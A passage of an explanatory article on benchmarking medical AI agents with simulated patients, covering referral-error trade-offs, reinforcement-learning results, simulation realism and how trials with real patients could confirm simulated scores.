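| GPT-5.4 | 56.3% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 58% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.2% | 31% |
| An agent that never refers anyone | 58.6% | 90% |

Under the new weights, MiniMax rises from fifth place among the models to second. An agent that never refers anyone would score higher than every model, although it would be the most dangerous. Even with the published mix, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores higher than that agent. This is why Chen and colleagues report missed and unnecessary referrals separately. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, 70%, but missed 67% of the necessary referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed 40%, but referred 72% of the patients who didn't need a specialist.

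The same calculation changes how to interpret a result from Chen and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning that penalises unsafe decisions. The model's diagnostic accuracy rose from 40.4% to 52.2%. Missed referrals fell from 89.6% to 82.1%, while unnecessary referrals rose from 21.1% to 26.1%.

| Change per 1,000 patients | 41% need referral | 10% need referral |
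|---|---|---|
| Missed referrals | 31 fewer | 8 fewer |
| Unnecessary referrals | 29 more | 45 more |

On the benchmark's case mix, the training prevents about one missed referral for each unnecessary referral it adds. In the practice that refers 10%, it adds about six unnecessary referrals for each missed one it prevents. That may still be worthwhile if the missed patients have cancer. The changes in missed and unnecessary referrals are both imprecise, since each corresponds to only about 15 test patients.

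*GPAgentBench-2K* also shows a risk of training in a simulation that is too simple. DoctorAgent-RL, another agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, was trained in an environment where a doctor could only ask questions and diagnose. It was right 41.0% of the time on this benchmark, hardly better than the untrained model. It spent 37% of its turns asking for information it already had, which the untrained model never did in the trajectories checked. The limited range of actions in training is a more likely cause than the make-up of its training patients, but the case shows that an agent can keep bad habits it learned in a simulation.

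To check realism, the researchers compared every processed file with the original record. Two senior physicians also rated a sample of full consultations highly for accuracy and realism. The dialogue is still artificial, because GPT-4o-mini plays the patients, with personas like PatientSim's. The record doesn't show how the patient would have answered questions the GP never asked. Tests that the GP didn't order come back as unavailable, which may give the agent a clue. The right decision about referral depends partly on local custom, so another network could accept a decision that this one would consider wrong.

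### Simulated scores and real patients

Few studies compare an agent's score on simulated patients with its results on real ones, though several come close. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, from Harvard Medical School and the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors on a series of tasks that included real emergency cases. In one case, it correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms. This is stronger evidence than results on invented patients. But the model read text about people the hospital had already treated, and didn't have to get the information from them itself. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots showed how much can go wrong at that stage.

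According to Libnanews, Microsoft has announced a study in which patients at the same Boston hospital will talk to MAI-DxO directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. The public accounts of the Tsinghua assistants include no such comparison. The Microsoft study has no results yet. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that the head of Microsoft AI expects major deployments in 2027.

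Using the same hospital would make a large difference between the simulated and real scores easier to trace to the conversation itself, because the new patients should resemble those in the emergency records more than patients elsewhere would. But success in Boston would be weak evidence of success in a rural practice.

Researchers could make such a comparison more informative by predicting the real score in advance. They would take the agent's simulated accuracy on each disease, weight it by the clinic's case mix, and test the agent on patients as they arrive. For the trained agent at the start of this section, the predicted score at a clinic with 5% rare diseases would be 88.1%. With 400 patients, chance could move the result by about three points either way. If the agent scored 75%, the shares of common and rare diseases couldn't explain the shortfall. The researchers would then look for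 differences between the clinic and the simulation in how patients present, how they describe their symptoms and how reliable the final diagnoses are. With only 20 patients, the margin would be about 14 points, so chance could explain a score of 75%.

Confirming that training improved the agent is harder, because the trial must also test the untrained version on comparable patients. The expected gain in that clinic is only 0.6 points, so a trial with an 80% chance of detecting it would need more than 40,000 patients for each version. A few dozen patients with rare diseases would be enough to confirm a rise from 40% to 90% in that group, but detecting the two-point loss on common diseases would still take thousands. Trials with real patients therefore also have a reason to include extra people with rare diseases. They too would have to report results for each disease, so that readers could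 reweight them to match the clinic's mix of patients.
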